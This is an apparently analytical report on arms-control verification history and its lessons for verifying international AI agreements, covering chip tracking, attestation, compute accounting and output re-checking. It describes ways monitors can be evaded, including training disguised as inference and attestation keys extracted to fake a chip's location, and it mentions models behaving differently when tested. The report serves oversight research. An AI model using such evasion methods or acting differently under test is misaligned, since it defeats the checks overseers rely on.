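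### A biological treaty without routine checks

The Biological Weapons Convention bans members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council. Since 1987, members have been supposed to exchange information each year about matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. Only about half have done so in recent years, and nobody routinely checks what they send.

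The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, partly because President Richard Nixon's advisers thought them of little military use. Both the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Convention, but the Soviet Union then greatly expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, where scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence was suspicious, but no inspector had the right to visit the site.

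The West learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Another, Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme that same year. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification and the reliance on self-reporting undermined the Convention. On detection, that is hard to dispute, since the Soviet Union cheated for most of two decades.

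It is less certain that inspections would have prevented the cheating. Soviet leaders might have refused to sign a treaty with inspections, as they had refused nuclear inspections, or they might have hidden the work better. Alibek later wrote that he had been sure the Americans had a secret programme of their own until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned. As a defector, he had reasons to present himself as misled. But if his belief was common in Moscow, earlier visits by each country to the other's sites might have removed one motive for the Soviet programme. In that case, the two countries would have been somewhat like the players in a stag hunt, each arming because it thought the other already had.

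Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. Their chairman's 2001 draft would have required members to declare their most relevant facilities, and would have let inspectors visit those facilities at random and investigate suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft that July. American officials argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat but could expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defences against biological attack. The negotiations collapsed, and the Convention still had no inspectors 25 years later.

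The two American objections, that the checks were too weak and that they were too strong, can both be true if ordinary laboratories are hard to inspect. A visitor might learn a good deal about a company's work but very little about whether someone could use the same equipment for weapons. Supporters of the protocol thought even a modest chance of exposure would make large programmes riskier. A programme as big as Biopreparat, with tens of thousands of employees, would have had a lot to conceal from random visitors, though a small one might have hidden its work easily.

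Most members probably comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. Biological weapons are hard to control and most governments have little use for them, so the treaty may work well enough without inspections for states that never wanted them. But members have no reliable way to identify the states that don't comply.

### Comparing the checks in 31 agreements

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, a comparison that Uppsala University published in September 2026, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six variables:

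- how many mechanisms the parties have for checking compliance
- how much access inspectors get
- whether inspections start automatically or a party can delay or reject them
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means, such as satellites

The table shows the scores that Wan and colleagues discuss individually.

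| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights over members' territory) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than those on less dangerous ones, but there were many exceptions. The most worrying is the Biological Weapons Convention. Wan and colleagues found that treaties with many members have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous. They think the politics of the negotiations explains the exceptions better than how dangerous the weapons are. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict checks because each had something the other wanted to inspect.

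This explanation fits the missile treaties well but not the Iran deal, which Wan and colleagues group with them. Only Iran had to open its nuclear facilities under that deal, and it agreed in return for relief from sanctions. An unequal bargain can apparently lead to strict checks too, if the stronger side has enough to offer or threaten.

The scores also depend on weights that Wan and colleagues chose. They gave the number of mechanisms and the depth of access a weight of 2 each, and automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life 1.5 each. They gave independent inspectors and national technical means lower weights because, they argued, these do not directly verify anything. One can question the low weight for independence, since an international inspectorate is the main advantage that a treaty with many members has over one in which two rivals inspect each other. The low weight pulls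 down the scores of treaties like the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wan and colleagues built an online tool that lets readers change the weights and see how the ranking shifts.

Some of the scores also look odd. The Antarctic Treaty lets its leading members send observers to any station on the continent at any time, yet it scores slightly below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The scores measure what negotiators wrote rather than how well it worked, so New START's 56.84 is the same whether or not Russia admits inspectors. The broad contrast between the missile treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention would probably hold under any sensible choice of weights, but a gap of one or two points means very little.

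Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting requirements for advanced AI more readily than deep access to AI systems and training data, which they consider harder to carry out and to justify. That is plausible for a treaty with nearly 200 members, most of which have no advanced AI to inspect. The United States and China are more like the two missile powers, since each would very much like to see inside the other's laboratories. They might agree to stricter checks on each other than they could persuade the rest of the world to adopt.

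## What inspections reveal besides compliance

The United States and China are both eager to learn about each other's AI laboratories, so each has a reason to keep the other's inspectors out. An inspector looking for a forbidden model may also learn how the permitted ones work. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses, so two rivals may both want an agreement but have no safe way to check it.

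### Too little access or too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A fears that state B may secretly arm. A needs enough access to deter B from cheating. But if B lets A learn too much, A would do better by attacking or building its own weapons than by keeping the agreement. The states can make a deal only if some level of access is both enough for A and safe for B.

In a simplified version of their formula, *q* is the chance that B's secret effort produces a new weapon before A responds, and *d* is the chance that A detects an unfinished effort. The weapon is worth *G* to B, the effort costs *k*, and the deal is worth *V*. B loses the deal if A detects the effort, and also if the effort succeeds, because A then sees the result. B therefore complies when

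(*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*)*V* ≥ *qG* − *k*.

With invented values of *q* = 0.1, *V* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, *d* has to be at least 0.33. If access good enough to raise *d* above 0.6 would also show A how to defeat B, both sides could accept any level of access that puts *d* between 0.33 and 0.6. But if the weapon were worth 80 to B instead of 50, *d* would have to be at least 0.67, and no level of access would be acceptable to both.

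Coe and Vaynman conclude from the full model that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because B could let A watch everything. Deals can fail because A cannot credibly promise not to use what else it learns. Inspections mean that A doesn't need to trust B, but B must still trust A a little, or at least be strong enough not to care what A finds out.

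### Palaces, warships and missile factories

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, think Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. Inspectors had good reason to visit his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also in charge of his bodyguards. His fears were reasonable, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

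Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if they had not endangered the regime, and that this would have prevented the 2003 war. The second claim is doubtful. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and they had found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons when the United States invaded the following March. By then the American government may have wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors reported.

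The arms talks between the world wars fit the theory better. The great powers limited their battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They could not agree to limit armies and air forces, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, and only inspectors could have told which it was making. Britain refused inspections partly because it was poorly armed. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

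In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might see stealth technology and other secrets. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. The imaging machine at Votkinsk could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

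Coe and Vaynman also explain that the Soviet leadership gave way because it had concluded that the generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing but not dangerous to reveal. This explanation does not require Gorbachev to have trusted Reagan, as Wheeler and colleagues think he did. But the danger of revealing something depends partly on what the other side is likely to do with it, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

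The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Better-designed inspections could not have prevented all of that spending, because the rivals had other reasons to arm.

### Telling weapons from civilian technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why inspections are riskier for some technologies than for others. It considers how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is also widely used, a close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. The study covers 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. The table gives an example of each combination.

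| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships between the world wars: limits that states checked without inspectors |
| Hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspections | Weapons in space since about 1970: no new limits |

Space weapons combine the two problems. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might help but could disclose enough to "create an unacceptable risk".

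Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be at least as difficult, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code and many industries and armed forces will use them. They suggest that states agree on how they may use AI rather than on what they may build, though states might then discover a violation only after it had done harm.

The history of missiles offers some hope, because technologies can become easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads. A decade later the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the missile limits of 1972, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that American satellites had already identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962. Better cameras and more distinctive missiles probably both helped.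 States might similarly agree to keep their biggest AI training runs in separate, declared data centres, although they would lose some flexibility.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. It asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union offered three (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

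The United States had reduced the number of inspections it asked for. Dean (1963) explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that it had first wanted one inspection for every five unexplained tremors. Soviet scientists estimated no more than 60 such tremors a year and American scientists estimated more, which gave a range of 12 to 20 inspections. After seismology improved, Dean, the chief American negotiator, told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, in November 1962 that the number should be nearer eight to ten. Dean argued that three would really mean one, because the United States would never dare to use up its last inspection.

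The two men spoke without an interpreter, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, somehow came to believe that Dean had offered to accept two to four inspections. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Khrushchev persuaded his colleagues to allow two or three and felt betrayed when President John F. Kennedy asked for more. In April 1963 he accepted that it had been "an honest misunderstanding", but by then he had put some effort into winning support for the offer at home and had gained nothing from it.

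Three inspections, or even seven, would probably have missed a single secret test. If inspectors chose at random among 60 tremors, one of which was a test, three visits would have a 5 per cent chance of including it and seven would have a 12 per cent chance. If six of the 60 were tests, the chances of choosing at least one would be about 28 per cent with three visits and 54 per cent with seven. The inspectors would still have to find the right spot and then recognise the evidence. *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18* took these steps into account and put the chance of discovering a violation at 1 in 100 with five inspections, or 3 in 100 with six and more generous assumptions.

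On the same day, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to prevent a significant test, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, had said earlier that month that six would be enough, although official policy was still ten. Foster's staff thought the Soviet Union might get away with one test or a few, but not with a series big enough to be useful. The CIA's director, John McCone, thought careful planners could hide a useful series by spreading it over several sites.

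Khrushchev was more worried about spies. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that in July 1962 the American ambassador in Moscow described him as "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so it had good reason to hide them. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on the way to a site, but admitted that he did not fully understand the Soviet difficulty.

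When Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman arrived in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that he had assured Khrushchev that the United States did not intend to spy. Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev answered that it would take the bacon as soon as that person looked away.

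The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where neither side thought it needed inspectors, but still allowed underground tests. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this outcome.

### How much checking is enough

Scientists could estimate how often seven inspections would miss a test, but they could not determine whether that risk was acceptable. Gallagher (2003), in *The Politics of Verification*, studied test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower's presidency to Clinton's and concluded that they depended on compromises about verification within governments as well as between them. Daley, who draws on this history, gives the example of exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the tremor. The muffling was real, but its usefulness to a cheater depended on the rock, the cost of digging and the other traces the work might leave.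 Opponents of a ban assumed that everything would go right for the cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulties.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents can complain only because secrecy keeps inspections weak, and that thorough inspections would satisfy even the hawks if states could safely allow them. That may be true of some hawks, but in April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called the safeguards inadequate and also opposed the test ban itself as contrary to the national interest, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). More inspections would have answered only the first objection. On the other side of the argument, Colonel Smith noticed that if secret tests could not change the military balance, as some supporters of the ban said, the United States hardly needed inspections and the Soviet Union was right to call them political.

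### Ways to reveal less

An information barrier is a device that takes a sensitive measurement but shows only the answer to an agreed question. For example, inspectors might want to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead. A detector can record the gamma rays from the plutonium inside, but the full reading could reveal details of the design. The device compares the reading with agreed criteria and lights a green or red lamp. American, Russian and British scientists have worked on prototypes, though no treaty has yet relied on one to check warheads.

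Both sides have to trust the device. The host may fear that the inspectors have hidden a recorder in it, and the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged the lamp. One solution is for the host to supply several identical machines and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Suppose there are ten machines, and the inspectors use one and dismantle three others. The host does best by rigging two, which gives only about a 13 per cent chance that the inspectors use one rigged machine and don't dismantle the other. This assumes that the inspectors would recognise a rigged machine if they saw one, which is difficult with modern chips.

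Managed access lets inspectors enter a sensitive site while the host limits what they see. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover equipment, log off computers and offer a random selection of rooms instead of all of them. New START's inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their shape. But a cover can hide a violation as easily as a legitimate secret, so someone has to judge whether the host's reason for using it is honest. When Iraq refused inspectors' requests, the Americans believed it was hiding weapons, while Saddam believed the requests were a pretext for espionage.

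International inspectors can keep a state's other secrets from its rival by reporting only whether the state complies. Coe and Vaynman note that this works only if both sides believe the inspectors are impartial and don't include the rival's spies. A government might reasonably doubt this after what happened in Iraq.

Joint tests of instruments can settle some technical arguments. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The disagreement was partly about geology. Seismic waves travel more efficiently through the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than under Nevada, so a Soviet explosion could look bigger than it was. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions. They used seismographs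 and a cable buried near the bomb, and worked out the shock wave's speed from how quickly it crushed the cable. In 1990, the two governments agreed on detailed verification rules and the treaty entered into force. However, the scientists had measured explosions that the hosts announced in advance, which is much easier than finding a secret one.

The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that met in Geneva from 1976, spent two decades developing and testing ways to monitor a complete nuclear test ban. Daley cites it as evidence that technical cooperation can come before political agreement, since the 1996 test ban treaty used much of its work. The experts showed what a network of seismographs could do, but US senators still had to decide whether it was good enough, and the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

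### When better analysis makes states share less

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this history to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare their largest AI training runs in advance. The agreement would provide warning without limiting what either side could build. Even so, it would appeal only to governments that did not expect a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

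To check the declarations, monitors would need records of how each side used its chips. They might also learn from these records how often a laboratory ran experiments, where its bottlenecks were and how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis. Satellite images, job advertisements and published research would help them infer what the records left out. AI makes such inferences easier, and a rival could store the records until it had a better model to analyse them. A government deciding what to hand over therefore has to guess what future systems could find in it.

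Daley thinks this could start a vicious circle. A government that fears such inferences supplies less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the first government more afraid of spying. Better analysis of the data can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Better analysis need not rule out an agreement, because it also lets monitors manage with less data. Suppose that A needs 40 units of data to check compliance and B can safely give 60. If a new model cuts A's needs to 20 and B's safe limit to 30, they can still agree. If B's limit falls to 15, they cannot. Daley does not show which is more likely. The danger also applies only to data that the rival has to supply. When a state can see more with its own satellites, it can ask for less access, which is why Coe and Vaynman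 expect better sensors to help arms control.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The country under inspection should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. This resembles an information barrier for a whole agreement, and it is harder to achieve than a single green lamp. One daily report on whether a data centre had exceeded a limit would reveal nothing else, but a year of such reports might show a laboratory's schedule. Daley therefore wants experts to test what leaks out when monitors ask the same question repeatedly or combine the answers with other information. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that the method would work against a determined state. No such design could stop an intelligence agency from drawing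 conclusions from other sources.

Daley also proposes that the two countries agree in advance which methods of cheating to test, and let independent teams replicate the results. A panel that both sides trusted would handle the most sensitive tests and publish only its conclusions and how uncertain they were. Its members would need access to both countries' secrets, and each government would have to trust them not to pass its secrets to the other. The Group of Scientific Experts had two decades for its work, but Daley thinks an AI counterpart would have to work in short cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises.

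## Which claims about AI can be checked

Declarations of large training runs, like those in Daley's imagined agreement, are harder to check than a count of chips but easier than a promise that a model is safe. The table ranks seven kinds of claim from easiest to hardest to check.

| Claim | Evidence and method | Readiness | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| These chips are at this site | Serial numbers, seals and cameras, with site visits | Inspectors could start now | Chips that nobody declared |
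| This site has this much compute | Number and type of chips, power supply, cooling | Inspectors could start now | How hard the operator works the chips |
| No large training run took place here | Activity records, power sensors, network taps, re-running samples of the work | Laboratory tests and first pilots | Work missing from the records, or split among many sites |
| This site runs only this model | A digital fingerprint of the model, network taps, re-running sampled answers | Laboratory tests and first pilots | Whether the records cover everything |
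| This model can or cannot do a certain thing | Tests of a confirmed model | Many tests exist, but they lag behind the models | Abilities that the tests did not bring out |
| This model is safe | Tests, incident records, the developer's safety argument | No agreed standard | Behaviour in new situations |
| Its developer means well | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence, past conduct | Old methods with unknown error rates | Most of it, including whether the developer will change its mind |

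The order is approximate and depends on how each claim is worded. An inspector can confirm that a building contains 5,000 chips by counting them. Confirming that there are no other chips in the country is much harder, because inspectors cannot establish this by visiting only declared sites, as nuclear inspectors discovered in Iraq.

### Where the chips are

AI chips are easier to track than many weapons because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines this requires, and only three companies make the special memory. An inventory could therefore begin at the factory:

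1. The manufacturer records each chip's serial number and buyer.
2. The buyer declares which data centre the chip is in.
3. Inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips, compare the serial numbers with the factory's records and look for signs of tampering.
4. They leave seals and cameras behind, so that they will notice if anyone removes a chip.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that such inspections could begin immediately, because they need access rather than new technology.

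Chips already in use are more of a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that more work could trace many of the others but would still leave roughly a million untraced. Epoch AI has found the locations of only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

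Satellites can help find the rest if they are in big data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of compute) draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks unusual from above. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus more on controlling known sites than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first if dangerous models come to need less compute.

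Several proposals would have chips report their own location, which would be less intrusive than visits. This is a form of attestation, a cryptographically signed record in which hardware or software reports what it ran. It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
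3. The verifier uses the public key to check the signature, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 km away.

Strictly speaking, this locates the key rather than the chip. The *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from today's chips and use it to fake a location. Rivals also have to worry about who made the chip. If China relied on attestation by Nvidia's chips, it would be trusting an American company, and the United States would have the same problem with Huawei's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of checks built into chips.

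### Whether a large training run took place

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ a day if it averages half that rate. Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can therefore work out the largest training run it could have done, and then subtract the work they can account for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "compute accounting".

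Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 290,000 chip-days, the remaining 10,000 could have supplied 4.3 × 10²³ operations. That is less than half of a limit of 10²⁴, so the site cannot have broken the limit that month. But if the same gap recurs every month, a secret run could pass the limit in the third month. Accounting for nearly 97 per cent of the chips' time is therefore enough to verify compliance for a single month, but not for a long agreement.

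Sensors can help fill such gaps by distinguishing training from inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a newer chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Software trained on the recordings could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stands out mainly because the chip updates the model at intervals, and the current changes during each update.

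Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four different ways. Software that had not seen the disguise before caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but adding a further test raised the rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so training that escaped detection would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

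A government might disguise undeclared work in a way nobody had thought of. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore trained a monitor only on recordings of the declared work and set it to raise an alarm at anything that looked different. On one H200 GPU, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

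That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 10,000 monitored chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off many at once. The monitor also depends on honest recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor stayed in alarm for almost all of the chip's idle time, which would have alerted inspectors to the problem. But when the recordings contained some training, the monitor could miss hidden training completely, so someone the inspectors trust would have to supervise the recording.

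A cruder method is to make large training runs physically impractical. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while answers to users are mostly short text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but only a slow connection to the outside. This would probably need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

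Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes checking that a site does only inference from checking that its training stays within agreed limits. The first is best suited to an agreement that stops all training. The second is technically harder, but it would let some training continue. Lui sees growing interest in doing the easier task first and cautions against relying almost entirely on it. Governments would give up much more by banning all training than by slowing it down, so they may be less willing to sign a ban.

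### From declaration to verdict

One of Amodo's examples of a useful claim is that a group of computers runs only a specific model that has passed certain tests. Put together, the methods in recent proposals could check this claim as follows:

1. The operator lists the chips in the cluster and gives the verifier a hash of the approved model. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the file, but does not reveal the contents.
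2. Inspectors count the chips, seal the cluster and fit a network tap, a device that copies traffic, to every cable that leaves it.
3. The taps produce a hash of each request and each answer. The operator keeps the full data but cannot change them later without the hashes giving it away.
4. The verifier chooses some of the answers at random.
5. The operator sends the data for those answers to a separate computer that both sides have inspected. This computer checks the data against the hashes and runs the approved model on the same requests.
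6. The verifier estimates how much chip time all the recorded work should have taken and compares it with the time available. Power sensors provide a second estimate.
7. Only the verdict leaves the inspected computer. It states whether the sampled answers came from the approved model and whether the records explain the chips' time.

For the network taps, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures the cluster's traffic for later checking. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other, but the gateway is still only a schematic design.

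Re-running the work may not reproduce the original output, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model given the same input 1,000 times produced 80 different outputs, even with randomness turned off. An honest operator could therefore fail a check that required identical outputs.

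Their solution depends on how language models choose words. A model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. The software usually adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the verifier use the same random numbers, they should nearly always pick the same token. When they do not, the verifier calculates

difference = highest total − total of the operator's token,

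using its own totals. Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.3 for "dog" and 5.2 for "cat", and the operator's answer was "cat". The difference is 0.1, which could easily be due to rounding. If "cat" had a total of only 2.3, the difference would be 3, and the operator probably used another model or other settings. One token proves little, so the verifier averages the differences over many.

In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model almost perfectly from a compressed version that stored its numbers less precisely. The method adds no overhead for the operator. It also takes the verifier fairly little computing power, because a model can often check a finished answer three to five times faster than write one. Re-running 1 per cent of a cluster's answers would therefore take roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per cent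 of the cluster's computing power. The method was less sensitive to small changes in one model's settings when the operator and verifier used different types of chip.

An agreement would also have to specify what happens after a mismatch. If each check had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the verifier did 300 checks a day, an honest operator would fail about three a day. A closer second check could resolve most of these. Without an agreed procedure for these second checks, hawks on the verifying side would soon have a long list of supposed violations.

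The inspected computer may be the hardest part to provide, since it would hold one side's model and run the other side's checks. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a "mutually verified data center" for such work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead has customers of AI companies re-run parts of the work in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor meant to keep out even the computer's owner. The method covers both training and inference, and customers can check many blocks of work at once. Rival governments would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer, which is also a weakness of attestation.

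Cryptography could in principle remove the need for a shared computer. Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Dong is right in principle, but for now the proofs take far too long to produce. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs 803 seconds to prove a single step of a fairly small language model. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

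If everything works, a positive verdict means that the approved model produced the sampled answers and that little chip time is unexplained. The verdict applies only to this cluster and doesn't establish whether anyone should have approved the model.

### What a model can do, and whether it is safe

A government testing what a rival's model can do must first confirm that it has the right model, since the rival could supply a weaker version. It can compare the hash of the model under test with the hash of the model in use. Both sides then approve the test software and run it in a trusted execution environment, which releases only the scores and hides the model from the testers and the test questions from the developer. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, basic versions of these tools will probably be available soon, but existing chips may not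 withstand attacks by a powerful state.

Test scores are better evidence of danger than of safety. Writing working attack code in a test shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions, more time or extra software. Dong adds that models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. MIRI thinks that evaluation is in its early stages and that models are improving faster than the ability to test them.

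Safety is harder to check than capability because the parties first have to agree on what it means. They could agree that a model is safe to release if it scores below 20 per cent on a test of knowledge about biological weapons. Inspectors could verify the score but not whether 20 per cent was the right limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the same distinction and leaves the choice of effective rules to other research. That choice is also political. Dong argues that Beijing cannot separate a testing system built around American companies' closed models from the interests of those companies, while safety pledges that outsiders cannot verify do little to reassure Washington.

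Another possibility is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular use of a model is safe. Airlines and oil companies already have to produce them. Outsiders can check the evidence and look for gaps in the reasoning, but someone still has to judge whether the argument is convincing. Two governments with different fears about AI could judge the same safety case differently.

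The developer's intentions are at the bottom of the table because no test of a model can reveal them. The same approved model might plan a hospital's budget or a military campaign. Evidence about intentions has to come from people and their records. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among its verification methods and adds that companies' self-reports are no substitute for outside oversight. Whistleblowers can reveal a secret plan, but their silence could mean either that there is no plan or that the few people who know of it are loyal.

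### How soon the methods could be ready

The main studies of AI verification seem to disagree about how much is possible today. Harack and colleagues deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly make a given amount of compute more powerful. They also supposed that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that. They then judged whether states could verify several kinds of agreement:

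| Agreement | If states began today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

On this view, the exchange of testing methods that Bessent hoped for is among the easy agreements to check, as long as neither side minds what the other does with the knowledge. The Shenzhen pledge about military decisions is closer to the hardest. A slowdown in training would require regulating data centres, and compliance with that can't be checked now but could be after five years of work.

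*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic about the near future. It agrees that most technical methods need years of research, but argues that verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, because inspectors with enough access can often check compliance instead. A secure processor that monitors an AI chip, for example, might take less than two years to design and test, and data centres could then add it to existing chips. Until then, governments would have to admit more inspectors.

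*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of verification:

- security features inside AI chips
- network taps
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

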